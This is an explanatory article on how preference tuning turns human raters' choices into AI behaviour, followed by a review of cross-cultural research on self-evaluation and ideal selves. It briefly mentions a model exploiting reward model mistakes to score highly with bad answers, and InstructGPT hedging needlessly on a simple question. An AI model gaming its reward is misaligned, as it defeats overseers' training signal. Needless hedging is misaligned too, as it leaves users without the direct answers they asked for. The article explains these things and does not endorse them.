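# Cultural variation in human rater preferences used to tune AI systems

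## How do human ratings become the values of an AI system?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude starts out as a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, so companies train it further. In one part of this training, called preference tuning, people compare answers the model has written to the same prompt, and engineers then change the model so that it produces more answers like the ones these people chose. The best-known form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who compare or score the answers are raters (called "labellers" or "annotators" in many papers), and the records of their choices are preference data.

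Raters are influenced by the culture they grew up in. Psychologists have found that cultures differ in how favourably people judge themselves and in the sort of person they would like to be. A rater who finds self-praise embarrassing may therefore steer an AI system differently from one who finds it healthy, depending first on what happens to their ratings.

### From a choice to a reward

Suppose a user asks a model for a sentence to send to his manager about his part in a successful website project. The model writes two drafts. In draft 1, the whole team worked hard and the user was glad to help with the redesign. In draft 2, he led the redesign, which made the project succeed. A rater picks draft 1.

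Engineers can learn little from one choice, so they collect many. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an early and unusually well-documented example. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI presented it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Their raters ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward, which predicts how much raters would like the answer.

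A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the numbers to the choices. If r1 and r2 are the rewards of answers y1 and y2, then

P(y1 chosen over y2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

If draft 1 has a reward of 1.2 and draft 2 a reward of 0.4, the difference is 0.8. Since exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and 1/1.45 is about 0.69, the formula predicts that raters will pick draft 1, the team-minded one, about 69 times in 100. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction, because only the difference enters the formula. Comparisons can therefore fix the rewards only relative to one another, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

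Engineers don't observe rewards directly, so they work backwards from raters' choices, adjusting the reward model until its predicted probabilities match those choices as closely as possible. If 69 out of 100 raters had chosen draft 1, the formula would give a best-fitting reward gap of 0.8. In practice, a single rater judged most of the InstructGPT comparisons, to save money, so a reward model has to estimate such percentages from thousands of loosely similar choices on other prompts. A preference that raters show when judging work emails can then affect the rewards for wedding speeches that nobody rated. The model also uses one set of rewards for all raters, so it can represent a firm split between two groups as mild indecision among everyone.

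### From a reward to behaviour

The language model now writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scored well. Engineers hold it back with a penalty. They look for the model that maximises

average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and τ sets the price of moving away. Without the penalty, Liu and colleagues explain, the language model may exploit the reward model's mistakes and collect high scores for bad answers.

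This problem has an exact solution. The new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/τ). If the starting model wrote the two drafts equally often and wrote nothing else, then with τ at 1 the odds on draft 1 become exp(0.8), or about 2.2 to 1. The tuned model writes draft 1 69 per cent of the time, exactly as often as raters chose it. With τ at 0.2, the odds become exp(4), or about 55 to 1, and the figure rises to 98 per cent. Real training only approximates this solution, but a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model still makes the tuned model favour the majority's preference more strongly.

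A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model. Liu and colleagues give the derivation. Rearranging the exact solution shows that the reward of an answer equals τ × log(new probability / old probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the difference r1 − r2. Engineers can then put the remaining terms into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the language model directly to the raters' choices, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. DPO is simpler to run, but it still assumes that a single scale of reward underlies all raters' choices.

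### What it means for reward data to encode values

In the simplest reward model, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer. Suppose there are only two features, modesty and detail. If raters regularly accept a less detailed answer because it is more modest, the fitted model gives modesty a large weight, and the ratio of the two weights is the amount of detail that makes up for a given loss of modesty. "The values encoded by reward data" are regular trade-offs of this kind, and the phrase does not imply that the system believes in modesty or anything else. The fitted reward may favour modest answers over proud ones, tactful over frank, secular over religious, or the reverse.

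A real reward model has thousands of unlabeled features, so researchers cannot look up the weight it puts on modesty. They have to infer it, for instance by scoring pairs of answers that differ in little besides modesty.

InstructGPT may have learned to favour caution over direct answers because of the instructions given to its raters. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, citing the weight of the ball and the material of the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility (admitting what one does not know). The raters may then have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference. Ouyang and colleagues did not test this explanation by retraining the system under different instructions. If they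 are right, the preference for caution came from the instructions, not the raters' cultures.

### Who the raters are and what they are told

From the start, teams have taught raters what to look for. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early attempt at the method, the researchers sent raters at the labelling company Scale AI instructions and about 100 of their own comparisons as examples. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that raters agreed with each other 72 per cent of the time about which of two summaries was better, where chance would give 50. Discussion evidently increases agreement, whatever people's initial tastes. Its researchers agreed with one another about 65 per cent of the time on the hardest pairs, but about 95 per cent of the time on pairs they had discussed.

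For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. Nineteen of them answered a survey about themselves. Of those who gave a nationality, 22 per cent were Filipino (about four people), 22 per cent Bangladeshi (about four) and 17 per cent American (about three). Roughly three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and nearly 90 per cent had a degree.

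It would be rash to conclude that InstructGPT acquired Filipino or Bangladeshi manners. Candidates had first to pass a screening on four criteria:

- agreement with the researchers about which texts were sensitive;
- agreement with the researchers' rankings of answers;
- the quality, in the researchers' judgement, of the candidate's own replies to delicate prompts;
- the candidate's own account of the topics and cultural groups for which he or she could recognise sensitive speech.

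The soft cut-off for agreement was 75 per cent, so a candidate whose upbringing led to very different rankings was less likely to get the job. Those hired worked from detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room. The instructions changed with the purpose of the ratings, so raters' priorities could shift without any change in their culture. Raters were to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. For borderline cases in those evaluations, they were to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

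Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the result depended on the particular raters. They split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and used them to predict the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 per cent, against 72.4 per cent for raters whose choices had been in the training data, so most of what a reward model had learned carried over to new individuals. But this was a mild test because all the raters had passed the same screening, and so few came from any one country that comparing countries was hardly possible. The team wrote that it had aligned the system to a specific group's preferences "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

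Anthropic, the maker of Claude, left more room for raters' own views than the other projects did. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that its researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not drop people for disagreeing. But those raters all lived in the United States, and 68 per cent were White.

These details date from 2022, and the large companies have published hardly any since. Chalkidis read the public documents on six families of models from five companies, up to GPT-5 in August 2025, looking for answers to the same ten questions about each, and found many of the answers in the early papers. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta reported collecting about 1.4 million comparisons but did not give the number of raters or their backgrounds. OpenAI published nothing further about its raters from GPT-4 on, and Anthropic's documents for Claude 3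 and Claude 4 mention only that it works with several data work platforms. Chalkidis also cites journalists' reports from 2023 onwards that companies outsource much of this labour to poorer countries. The companies do not acknowledge this in their technical documents.

According to *Users as Annotators* (2025), major companies employ teams of full-time raters. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many preference judgements come from a very small pool of raters, sometimes inside the developer's own organisation. Users also rate responses. In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) reproduce a ChatGPT screen that prompts the user to choose between two responses, and they presume that the choice will help train a later reward model.

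Projects outside the large companies disclose more about how they collect ratings. The Polish consortium behind *PLLuM* (2025), a family of language models for Polish, began collecting ratings in September 2024 from its own members and from contractors it selected using trial tasks. Raters received individual reports on their errors and attended group debriefings, partly so that they would interpret the guidelines more consistently. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle private information, paid 599 raters living in more than 20 countries £10 an hour. Raters chose between two answers and explained their choice before seeing a language model's analysis of both, so that the analysis would not anchor their first judgement. They could then revise the choice before saving it, so a revised choice partly reflects the model's analysis.

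### Written principles and AI feedback

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters to produce preference data. In the method that Anthropic calls Constitutional AI, and the field more broadly calls reinforcement learning from AI feedback, developers write down principles and prompt a language model to follow them in its answer. They pair this answer with one that the model wrote without the principles and treat the principled one as preferred, so no human has to compare the two. A language model can also choose between two existing answers. Anthropic's principles for Claude drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and included an encouragement to consider non-Western perspectives. Culture can also enter through whoever drafts or selects the principles. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* similarly argues that synthetic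 feedback shifts decisions away from the many people who contribute data and toward the judging model and those who prompt it.

Chalkidis finds that this practice is spreading. Meta stated that most of Llama 3's training data was model-generated, and the latest OpenAI and Anthropic documents in his audit do not explain whether or how human ratings are used in training. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly reward answers that pass an automatic check, which does not depend on raters' preferences. Outsiders therefore cannot work out from public information what share of a current assistant's reward comes from people choosing between answers.

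Raters' own culture can therefore directly influence a rating only where a person still makes the choice and the instructions leave it open. Guidelines cover false claims and dangerous advice in some detail, but probably give much less guidance on whether a draft email should share the credit. If so, raters' discretion is largely over tone and self-presentation, where cultural ideas about the self would be most likely to show. An AI judge may also pass on some preferences of the earlier raters whose choices shaped it.

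### The chain from culture to behaviour

Culture is thought to shape how raters see themselves, which affects the answers they choose, then the reward, and finally the tuned model's behaviour. In the example of the two drafts, a woman grows up among people who consider self-praise bad manners, and she comes to want to be modest. As a rater, she prefers the draft that credits the team, even though it describes a stranger. Enough other raters make the same choice that the reward model favours modest drafts in general. After tuning, the assistant writes modest drafts even for users who have never met anyone like her.

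Each step can fail on its own. People may admire modesty in themselves but want a machine to be bolder, or they may just follow the rating guidelines. Even if every step holds, the effect may be small. If each of the four steps passed on half of the cultural difference it received, and nothing else connected culture to the model's behaviour, only a sixteenth would remain. But the last step, tuning, can amplify the difference. In the earlier calculation with τ, it turned a 69 per cent preference into a 98 per cent tendency, so a faint cultural difference in the ratings could still be obvious in the model's writing.

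## How do self-evaluation and ideal selves differ between cultures?

Psychologists were studying the first step in that chain, how a culture affects the way its members see themselves, decades before anyone tuned a chatbot. They mostly gave questionnaires to university students, especially in Japan, Canada and the United States. Some measured how favourably people judge themselves, and others measured what sort of person people would like to be. These can differ, since two equally modest people may not want the same amount of confidence.

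### Actual, ideal and ought selves

The usual vocabulary comes from the American psychologist Tory Higgins. Higgins (1987), in *Self-Discrepancy*, distinguished three descriptions of a person:

- the actual self, made up of the attributes that someone believes you have;
- the ideal self, the attributes that someone hopes or wishes you had;
- the ought self, the attributes that someone believes you have a duty to have.

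The "someone" can be you or a person who matters to you, such as your mother or closest friend, so there are six descriptions. The two descriptions of your actual self, especially your own, make up what people normally mean by a self-concept. Higgins called the other four self-guides, because people try to live up to them. Self-guides can conflict, as in his example of a woman who wants to succeed in a profession while others believe she ought to be a housewife and mother.

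In Higgins's theory, people who fall short of an ideal tend to feel sad or disappointed because they are missing something good, while people who fall short of a duty tend to feel anxious because they expect something bad, such as punishment or blame. Not everyone has every self-guide, and some people may live mainly by ideals and others mainly by duties. The rater who picked the team-minded draft may therefore have chosen it because she admires modesty or because she thinks people are supposed to be modest.

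Higgins and his colleagues measured the gap between the actual and the ideal self by asking people to list the traits of each in their own words. Coders compared the two lists. If a man describes himself as shy, kind and careful, and would like to be outgoing, kind and rich, the coders find one contradiction (shy and outgoing) and one match (kind). The score is contradictions minus matches, here zero, and a higher score means a larger actual-ideal discrepancy.

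This works less well across languages. Heine (1996), in *Culture and the Need for Positive Self-Regard*, a doctoral thesis comparing Canada and Japan, pointed out that coders would have to be equally strict about what counts as a synonym in English and in Japanese, and that one language may have more words for a given trait. He instead gave everyone the same list of traits to rate on a numerical scale, so that he could calculate the discrepancy by subtraction. The drawback is that the researcher chooses the traits, and much of the later debate is about which ones to choose.

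### Independent and interdependent selves

A person's upbringing determines the content of Higgins's categories. In 1991 Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama proposed that this content differs between cultures because they teach different ideas of what a person is. As Heine summarises it, people with an independent self see themselves as separate from others and define themselves by inner attributes such as abilities, traits and attitudes. Their main task in life is to discover and express these attributes. People with an interdependent self find meaning in relationships, roles and duties, and their main task is to belong, which often requires them to restrain their own wishes. Heine places the independent self in the West, particularly in the North American middle class, and the interdependent self in Asia, Latin America, Africa and southern Europe. Both outlooks occur everywhere, but each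 culture rewards one more than the other.

Thinking well of your inner attributes is reassuring if your standing as a person depends on them, but if it depends on fitting in, you may do better to look for faults that others could object to and work on them. Heine, Lehman, Markus and Kitayama drew on this difference in *Is There a Universal Need for Positive Self-Regard?* (1999). They argued that the need to see oneself positively, as psychologists usually conceive it, grew out of North American culture and that the evidence for it in Japan was scant. American psychologists had treated it as a basic human need.

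Heine and his co-authors objected that psychologists treat "good" self-esteem and "positive" self-esteem as the same thing. They argued that a person could be in good standing with herself without rating her qualities highly. In Japan, on their account, people affirm that they are proper members of their group by staying critical of themselves. They did not deny that people everywhere want some kind of approval, and they allowed for a broader kind of self-esteem that comes from meeting the standards of one's own culture.

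### The evidence for a difference

Heine's thesis contains several of the experiments behind this view. In one, students estimated what percentage of people were better than themselves on each of ten traits. If nobody is biased, the average answer should be close to 50. European-Canadians averaged 25.6 per cent, Asian-Canadians 31.4 and Japanese 45.6. To test whether Japanese students make up for personal modesty by thinking highly of their groups, Heine asked the same question about a member of each student's family. The averages, in the same order, were 21.0, 24.2 and 34.6 per cent. The Japanese students rated their relatives more favourably than themselves, but less favourably than the Canadians rated theirs.

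In a second study he asked students at pairs of rival universities to rate both schools. Japanese students rated their own university below the rival for reputation, facilities, education and their graduates' prospects, but thought their fellow students were more considerate, more interesting and easier to get along with. A person who plays down her own part in a project therefore does not necessarily want to glorify the team, and the draft that says the whole team worked hard may appeal to a Japanese rater less than one would expect from the word "interdependent".

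Heine and his supervisor, Darrin Lehman, published a third study, on ideals, in 1999. Heine began with 20 traits that Japanese students thought important for success in Japan and 20 that he judged important in Canada. One class in each country rated all 40, and he kept the 20 that scored highest in one country or the other. The participants were 161 students in Kyoto, and 151 students of Asian heritage and 90 of European heritage at the University of British Columbia. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated how accurately each trait described themselves, the person they would ideally like to be, and the average student of their own sex.

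The average distance between the actual and the ideal self was 1.49 points for the Japanese, 1.25 for the Asian-Canadians and 1.20 for the European-Canadians. The Japanese and European-Canadian averages differ by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals within a group vary), so many European-Canadians were further from their ideals than many Japanese. The Japanese placed the average student about as far from the ideal as themselves. The European-Canadians placed the average student 1.44 points away, so they saw themselves as closer to their ideals than their peers were.

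Falling short of their ideal selves also seemed less distressing for Japanese students. In all three groups, students who fell further short reported more symptoms of depression, but the correlation was weaker among the Japanese (0.30) than among the European-Canadians (0.53). Heine took this as a sign that dissatisfaction with oneself is a more ordinary part of Japanese life.

A discrepancy can be large because the ideal is high or because the actual self is low, so it helps to look at the ideals separately. These are the ranks of some of the 20 traits by how much students wanted to have them, with 1 for the most wanted:

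| Trait | Japanese | Asian-Canadian | European-Canadian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confident | 20 | 6 | 1 |
| Happy | 18 | 1 | 2 |
| Hard-working | 19 | 4 | 9 |
| Creative | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Decisive | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| Considerate | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| Gets along well with others | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Cooperative | 17 | 15 | 19 |

The European-Canadians wanted self-confidence more than any other trait on the list, and the Japanese wanted it least. A general habit of giving high or low ratings cannot produce this reversal, because ranks compare traits within a group. The Japanese hardly shared the Canadian ideal of confidence, which also explains why the discrepancy between their actual and ideal selves was, if anything, smaller than the Canadians' on this trait (1.48 points against 1.80, a difference that could be chance).

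The rest of the table fits the theory less well. An interdependent ideal self should presumably be cooperative, yet the Japanese participants ranked cooperativeness 17th and put creativity and decisiveness at the top. They may have ranked highly the traits they felt they lacked, since they also saw themselves as furthest from their ideal in creativity and decisiveness. When Heine asked which traits matter for success in one's society, all three groups ranked getting along with others first.

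By 2005 there were enough studies for a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. *In Search of East Asian Self-Enhancement* (Heine and Hamamura, 2007) combined the published studies that had compared self-enhancement in Westerners and East Asians (Chinese, Koreans and Japanese). These studies used 31 methods and included more than 33,000 participants. The paper reports each result as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Psychologists usually call a d above 0.7 large.

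In 88 of 91 direct comparisons, Westerners self-enhanced more than East Asians, and the average difference was d = 0.84. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen Westerner will self-enhance more than a randomly chosen East Asian about 72 times in 100. The difference between the groups is large, but it is a poor guide to any one person. Heine and Hamamura included only published studies, which could exaggerate the average if journals had rejected studies that found no difference. They checked for the lopsided pattern of results this would produce and did not find it.

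They also compared each group's self-ratings with a benchmark, such as its rating of the average student. Westerners rated themselves higher by 0.87, while East Asians showed almost no difference (−0.01). People of East Asian descent living in the West fell in between at 0.52, slightly closer to the Western average. Living in the West may have changed them, or people who already thought in a more Western way may have been more likely to emigrate. Either way, a rater's ancestry is a weak substitute for knowing where he or she grew up. American companies that recruit people of Asian descent in the United States will see a smaller version of any difference that exists.

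### The case that everyone self-enhances

Constantine Sedikides, Lowell Gaertner and their colleagues hold that the motive to think well of oneself is equally strong everywhere, and that culture determines only how, and through which traits, people satisfy it. On their account, someone raised to value achievement will think herself unusually clever, while someone raised to value harmony will think herself unusually considerate. A researcher who asks both only about cleverness will wrongly conclude that only the first has an inflated view of herself.

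Several studies fit this account. In 2003, Sedikides, Gaertner and Yoshiyasu Toguchi reported that Japanese participants showed a strong self-enhancing bias, as Brown and Kobayashi had found a year earlier. Students in Singapore have rated themselves above the average student at their school. Even Heine's thesis offers some support. His Japanese students estimated that only 39 per cent of people were more considerate than they were and only 40 per cent more dependable, both clearly below the 50 per cent expected without bias. But for loyalty and cooperativeness, which a harmony-loving culture should prize at least as much, their estimates were 48 and 50 per cent.

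Heine's side replied that nearly all the favourable studies asked people to compare themselves with an average person. This method is known to be flawed because people tend to rate almost any individual, not just themselves, above the average of that individual's group. If a student rates herself above the average student but would do the same for a classmate picked at random, her answer is weak evidence of high self-regard. Heine and Hamamura found that studies with this flaw showed larger self-enhancement effects in every culture, and that East Asians tended to be self-critical when studied with other methods. In *Why the better-than-average effect is a worse-than-average measure of self-enhancement*, Hamamura, Heine and Takemoto (2007) examined the conflict between methods and again concluded that East Asians do not seem motivated to self-enhance.

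Sedikides and Gaertner, now with Jack Vevea, had meanwhile done their own meta-analyses and found self-enhancement in both East and West. They left out effects they considered "unvalidated" or "irrelevant" to their hypothesis. They reasoned that if people flatter themselves only on traits they value, a study can't test the idea without establishing what its participants value. But in *Which studies test whether self-enhancement is pancultural?*, their critics noted that all 24 excluded effects came from methods other than comparison with the average, so the exclusions had in practice favored that disputed method. When the critics put all the effects back, they found no support for universal self-enhancement.

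In his study of ideals, Heine also tested the central claim within each person, by checking whether people flatter themselves more on the traits they consider more important. The correlation between a trait's importance and the student's advantage over the average student was 0.08 among European-Canadians and 0.03 among the Japanese. The first correlation is tiny, the second could be chance, and the difference between them was not significant. Heine and Hamamura cite further studies in which East Asians self-enhanced less on important traits, and others in which they self-enhanced more. These results only weakly support the claim that everyone self-enhances on the traits they value, but they don't rule it out.

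The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Brown and Kobayashi's study is often cited as evidence that self-enhancement is universal. Heine and Hamamura put the bias in that study at d = 0.75 for the 23 Japanese students and d = 1.94 for the 35 European-Americans. Even with the method most favourable to universalism, the Japanese students showed much less bias. The two sides still dispute whether East Asians self-enhance less or not at all, and whether the underlying motive is the same. Gaertner and Sedikides returned to the subject in a 2025 chapter.

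### Belief or presentation?

The other half of the universalist case is that East Asians may think as well of themselves as anyone else but be too polite to say so on a questionnaire. Sedikides, Gaertner and Cai (2015) review evidence that people in the East report more modesty and lower self-esteem than people in the West, but that the difference in self-esteem disappears once researchers control for modesty. Easterners also self-enhance when they are competing and efface themselves when they are cooperating, and they gain more from other people's praise than from praising themselves. People in both regions therefore seem to share a motive to self-enhance but express it differently.

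The statistical part of the argument is less decisive than it seems. If you compared the heights of basketball players and jockeys after controlling for leg length, the difference would shrink, but nobody would conclude that the two groups are equally tall. Similarly, if a culture teaches modesty and modesty lowers people's opinion of themselves, then controlling for modesty removes the effect researchers wanted to measure. The result is therefore consistent with both sincere humility and high self-regard hidden by politeness.

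Measures that don't require people to describe themselves should work better, but their results conflict. In the Implicit Association Test, participants sort words at speed, which shows how readily they associate themselves with positive words rather than negative ones. East Asians score about as high as Westerners. Of the 30 methods that Heine and Hamamura used to compare the two groups, this was the only one that did not show more self-enhancement in the West. Universalists interpret this as evidence of private self-regard that modesty hides. But these scores may reflect how much people like themselves, which doesn't require believing that they are better than others.

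As a behavioural measure, Heine recorded how long students looked at their results before deciding whether they had succeeded or failed. Canadians took about 100 seconds to accept failure and 81 to accept success, as though they needed more convincing of bad news. Japanese students took 97 seconds to accept failure and 102 to accept success, a difference that could be chance. Students seem unlikely to have faked these timings out of politeness. However, the groups were small (57 Canadians and 58 Japanese), the number of results that Canadians looked at did not differ reliably between the two decisions, and Heine called the evidence somewhat limited. In another experiment, he had students choose between CDs and then measured how much more they came to favour the one they chose, a common way of reassuring oneself about a decision. Canadian students showed this shift, but Japanese students did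 not.

Whether people describe themselves modestly out of humility or politeness probably differs from person to person, and a questionnaire cannot distinguish the two. This may not matter much for training an AI system, because a rater who privately thinks highly of herself but considers it rude to say so could choose the same draft as a rater who is truly humble.

### How much of a good thing people want

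Most of this research concerns the actual self, but Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) studied ideals in *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?* In two studies, with 2,392 and 6,239 participants, they asked people what level of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health, self-esteem and intelligence they would choose if they could choose freely, and how long they would choose to live. The researchers expected that people would not want as much as possible of each in what they call holistic cultures, where people pay more attention to context and expect life to contain change and contradiction. Wanting the maximum is less sensible if good fortune tends to turn into its opposite.

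People in holistic cultures chose more moderate levels for themselves for all seven. For self-esteem, the lower ideals came from China, Hong Kong, India and Japan, and the higher ones from Australia, Chile, Peru, Russia and the United States. This division differs from the one between the West and everyone else, because Chile, Peru and Russia are in the higher group.

When Hornsey and colleagues asked about ideal levels for society, the difference vanished. A general reluctance to use the ends of a rating scale should have lowered both sets of answers, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The result also shows that people's ideals for themselves can differ from their ideals for everybody. A rater judging an AI's advice to a stranger could apply either standard.

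Hornsey's result also seems to conflict with Heine's. Japanese people's more moderate ideals should be easier to reach, yet Heine found Japanese people further from their ideals than Canadians. Both results can be right if Japanese people rate their actual selves low enough to leave a wider gap. The questions also differed, since Hornsey's were about broad conditions such as happiness and Heine's were about 20 specific traits. Hornsey and colleagues did not analyse how much self-esteem people actually had.

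### Pakistan

Vaughan-Johnston, Imtiaz and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing self-esteem discrepancies in Pakistan and Canada*, asked students in Islamabad and southern Ontario to rate from 1 to 7 how much they liked themselves, how much they would ideally like themselves, and how much they ought to. Pakistan interested the researchers because it does not fit the usual contrast. They describe Canada as a dignity culture, where people are supposed to have worth in their own eyes, and Pakistan as an honour culture, where a person's worth depends on reputation and needs confirmation from others. Pakistan also shares with India a South Asian tradition that they consider self-effacing.

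In the first study, with 286 Pakistanis and 216 Canadians, the Pakistani students liked themselves slightly more than the Canadians did (5.21 against 4.89). The Pakistanis' average ideal was 5.22, almost identical to their actual self-esteem, while the Canadians' was 6.31. More than three quarters of the Canadians wanted to like themselves more, and under 4 per cent wanted to like themselves less. The Pakistanis split almost evenly between wanting more self-esteem, wanting less and being content. Ought self-esteem followed the same pattern as ideal self-esteem in both countries.

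A smaller second study found a similar pattern, with a discrepancy of 0.47 points in Pakistan and 1.53 in Canada. Canadians believed more strongly that high self-esteem helps a person reach goals and succeed, while Pakistanis believed more strongly that it helps a person support and care for others. A general tendency to agree or disagree with statements cannot explain both differences, because they run in opposite directions. In the first study, beliefs about personal benefits accounted statistically for only about a tenth of the national difference in ideal discrepancies.

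Wording may explain some of the remaining difference. The Pakistani students answered in English, the language of their academic work, but the closest Urdu equivalents of "high self-esteem" include words for selfishness and arrogance. If those associations carry over into English, some students may have turned down high self-esteem because it suggested arrogance to them. The samples were mostly women (95 per cent of the Pakistanis in the first study), though the results held when the researchers took gender into account.

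These results, together with Heine's work, rule out a simple contrast between contented Westerners and self-critical people elsewhere. Japanese students were further from their ideals than Canadians, and Pakistani students were closer to theirs. The larger Japanese gap seems to come from a low view of the actual self, and the smaller Pakistani gap from a modest ideal. The comparison is loose, because liking oneself is not the same as rating oneself on 20 traits. Still, someone who used Japanese data to predict a Pakistani rater's preferences could get the direction wrong.

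### Latin America

Latin America is a harder test for the theory of independent and interdependent selves. Psychologists usually class Latin Americans as interdependent, so under the theory they should self-enhance little. Salvador et al. (2025) tested this prediction in three studies with 1,246 people.

One study compared 201 Mexican with 201 European-American adults. Both groups rated themselves above the average member of their community on positive traits, but the Mexican adults did so by less (0.40 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.67). When people estimated what share of their community surpassed them, the researchers found no clear overall difference between the groups.

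Both tasks involve a comparison with others in general, the method Heine distrusts. The second study avoided this by asking students to draw their social network with a circle for each person. The researchers then compared the size of the student's own circle with the average size of the friends' circles. Colombians and European-Americans drew themselves larger than their friends, by similar amounts. Japanese students drew themselves and their friends the same size, to within a millimetre. This is a further argument against the view that East Asian modesty is only good manners, although a person with modest habits may also draw modestly.

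Self-enhancement is therefore not limited to people with an independent sense of self. Salvador and her colleagues think it serves different purposes in different cultures. Many Latin Americans value *simpatía*, or being warm and agreeable with others, and friends who constantly compliment each other may come to think well of themselves too. In the third study, students in Ecuador and the United States wrote for two minutes about either their similarities to family and friends or their differences from them, and then drew their social networks. Reminding Ecuadorians of their ties to others made them self-enhance more. Those who had written about similarities drew themselves 8.5 millimetres larger than their friends, compared with 4.3 millimetres for those who had written about differences.

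This last result would be weak evidence on its own. The researchers did not preregister the experiment, and the Americans in it showed no effect, although earlier work had found that thinking about independence made Americans more self-enhancing. The finding that Latin Americans self-enhance is much better supported, because it appeared in three countries and on three measures.

The Mexican data also count against Sedikides's view that people flatter themselves most on the traits their culture prizes. Mexicans prize the friendly, polite and pleasant traits that make up *simpatía*, but they gave themselves an advantage of only 0.12 points on those traits, compared with 0.59 on others such as persistence and reliability. This evidence is not conclusive, because Salvador had not planned the test and Americans showed the same pattern in a milder form.

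### What is secure and what is disputed

The best-supported finding, though also the narrowest, is that East Asians on average judge themselves less favourably than Westerners do when researchers ask them to rate themselves. Universalists do not deny this difference, but they explain it in another way. There is also reasonably good evidence that people in several Asian countries want less extreme amounts of self-esteem and happiness for themselves. Fewer studies support this finding, though two of them were very large.

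The reason for this is much less clear. Nobody has shown how much of East Asian modesty is sincere, and evidence from Latin America contradicts what once seemed to explain it, that people with an interdependent sense of self are more modest. The evidence also has large geographic gaps. The comparisons described here include no African countries, and their South Asian data come mainly from students in one Pakistani city and a single measure in India. Many of the Japanese data are from the 1990s.

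These experiments also provide limited evidence about AI raters. Participants rated themselves, their families, their universities and their ideals, whereas AI raters typically choose between two pieces of writing about somebody else.

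## Does a rater's view of the self affect which AI answer the rater prefers?

When a rater chooses between two answers to a stranger's request, her view of herself could affect her choice in three ways. She might judge the answers by the person she would like to be. She might compare them with what she would say about herself, in which case her self-evaluation would determine how much praise or criticism sounds right. Or her culture's idea of what a person is might shape what she expects an assistant to do. Most of the evidence comes from choices about doctors, leaders and imaginary machines.

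### One request, two answers

Suppose a hospital administrator asks an assistant to draft the self-appraisal for her annual review. She says that she led a team of five that moved the hospital to a new booking system, that waiting times fell by a fifth, and that staff training began three weeks late. In answer A, she led the move, cut waiting times by a fifth and is ready for a larger project. In answer B, she and four colleagues made the move together, waiting times fell by a fifth, and she should have started the training sooner. Both are fair accounts of what she told the assistant.

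If raters use their ideal self as the standard, a rater who wants to be self-confident will tend to choose A, regardless of how confident she is now. The Japanese students Heine studied hardly shared the Canadian ideal of confidence, so Japanese raters should choose A less often than Canadian raters. They may not care much that B credits the team, since cooperativeness also ranked low among the Japanese students' ideals.

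If raters judge answers by how they evaluate themselves, a rater who thinks well of her own work will find answer A normal and answer B needlessly harsh. A self-critical rater will notice that A leaves out the late training, and B will sound more believable to her even if she doesn't admire modesty. The same habit should also affect how raters score answers that praise or criticise the user directly, such as comments on an essay.

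A low opinion of oneself could have the opposite effect and make praise more welcome. *PACIFIC* (2026), a project on matching AI answers to users' personalities, uses both ideas. For traits such as extraversion and agreeableness, it assumes that people prefer things that reinforce their self-concept (self-congruity theory). For neuroticism, it assumes that people look for what they lack, so anxious users prefer guarantees and predictability. The researchers built these assumptions into their data labels, so the labels can't be used to confirm them.

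A rater's view of the self may also affect what the rater thinks an assistant is for. The administrator asked for a draft and did not ask anyone to point out her mistakes. A rater with an independent view of the self may see an assistant as a tool for carrying out the user's wishes, and so think that B oversteps. A rater with an interdependent view may see it as closer to a colleague, who is right to suggest that she admit the late training before the manager brings it up.

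Comparing Pakistan with Canada would help separate the effect of ideals from the effect of self-evaluation, because the Pakistani students had a lower ideal for confidence than the Canadians but no lower opinion of themselves. Pakistani raters should choose B more often than Canadians if raters follow their ideals, but about equally often, or slightly less, if they follow their self-evaluation. Comparing Japan with Canada would not separate the two effects, because Japanese students were both less keen on confidence and more critical of themselves.

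Changing the administrator's request would isolate the effect of the assistant's role. If she asks for a draft that shares the credit and names a weakness, B follows her request and A goes against it. Raters who want an obedient tool should then favour B, while raters' ideals and self-evaluation should affect their preferences in the same way as before.

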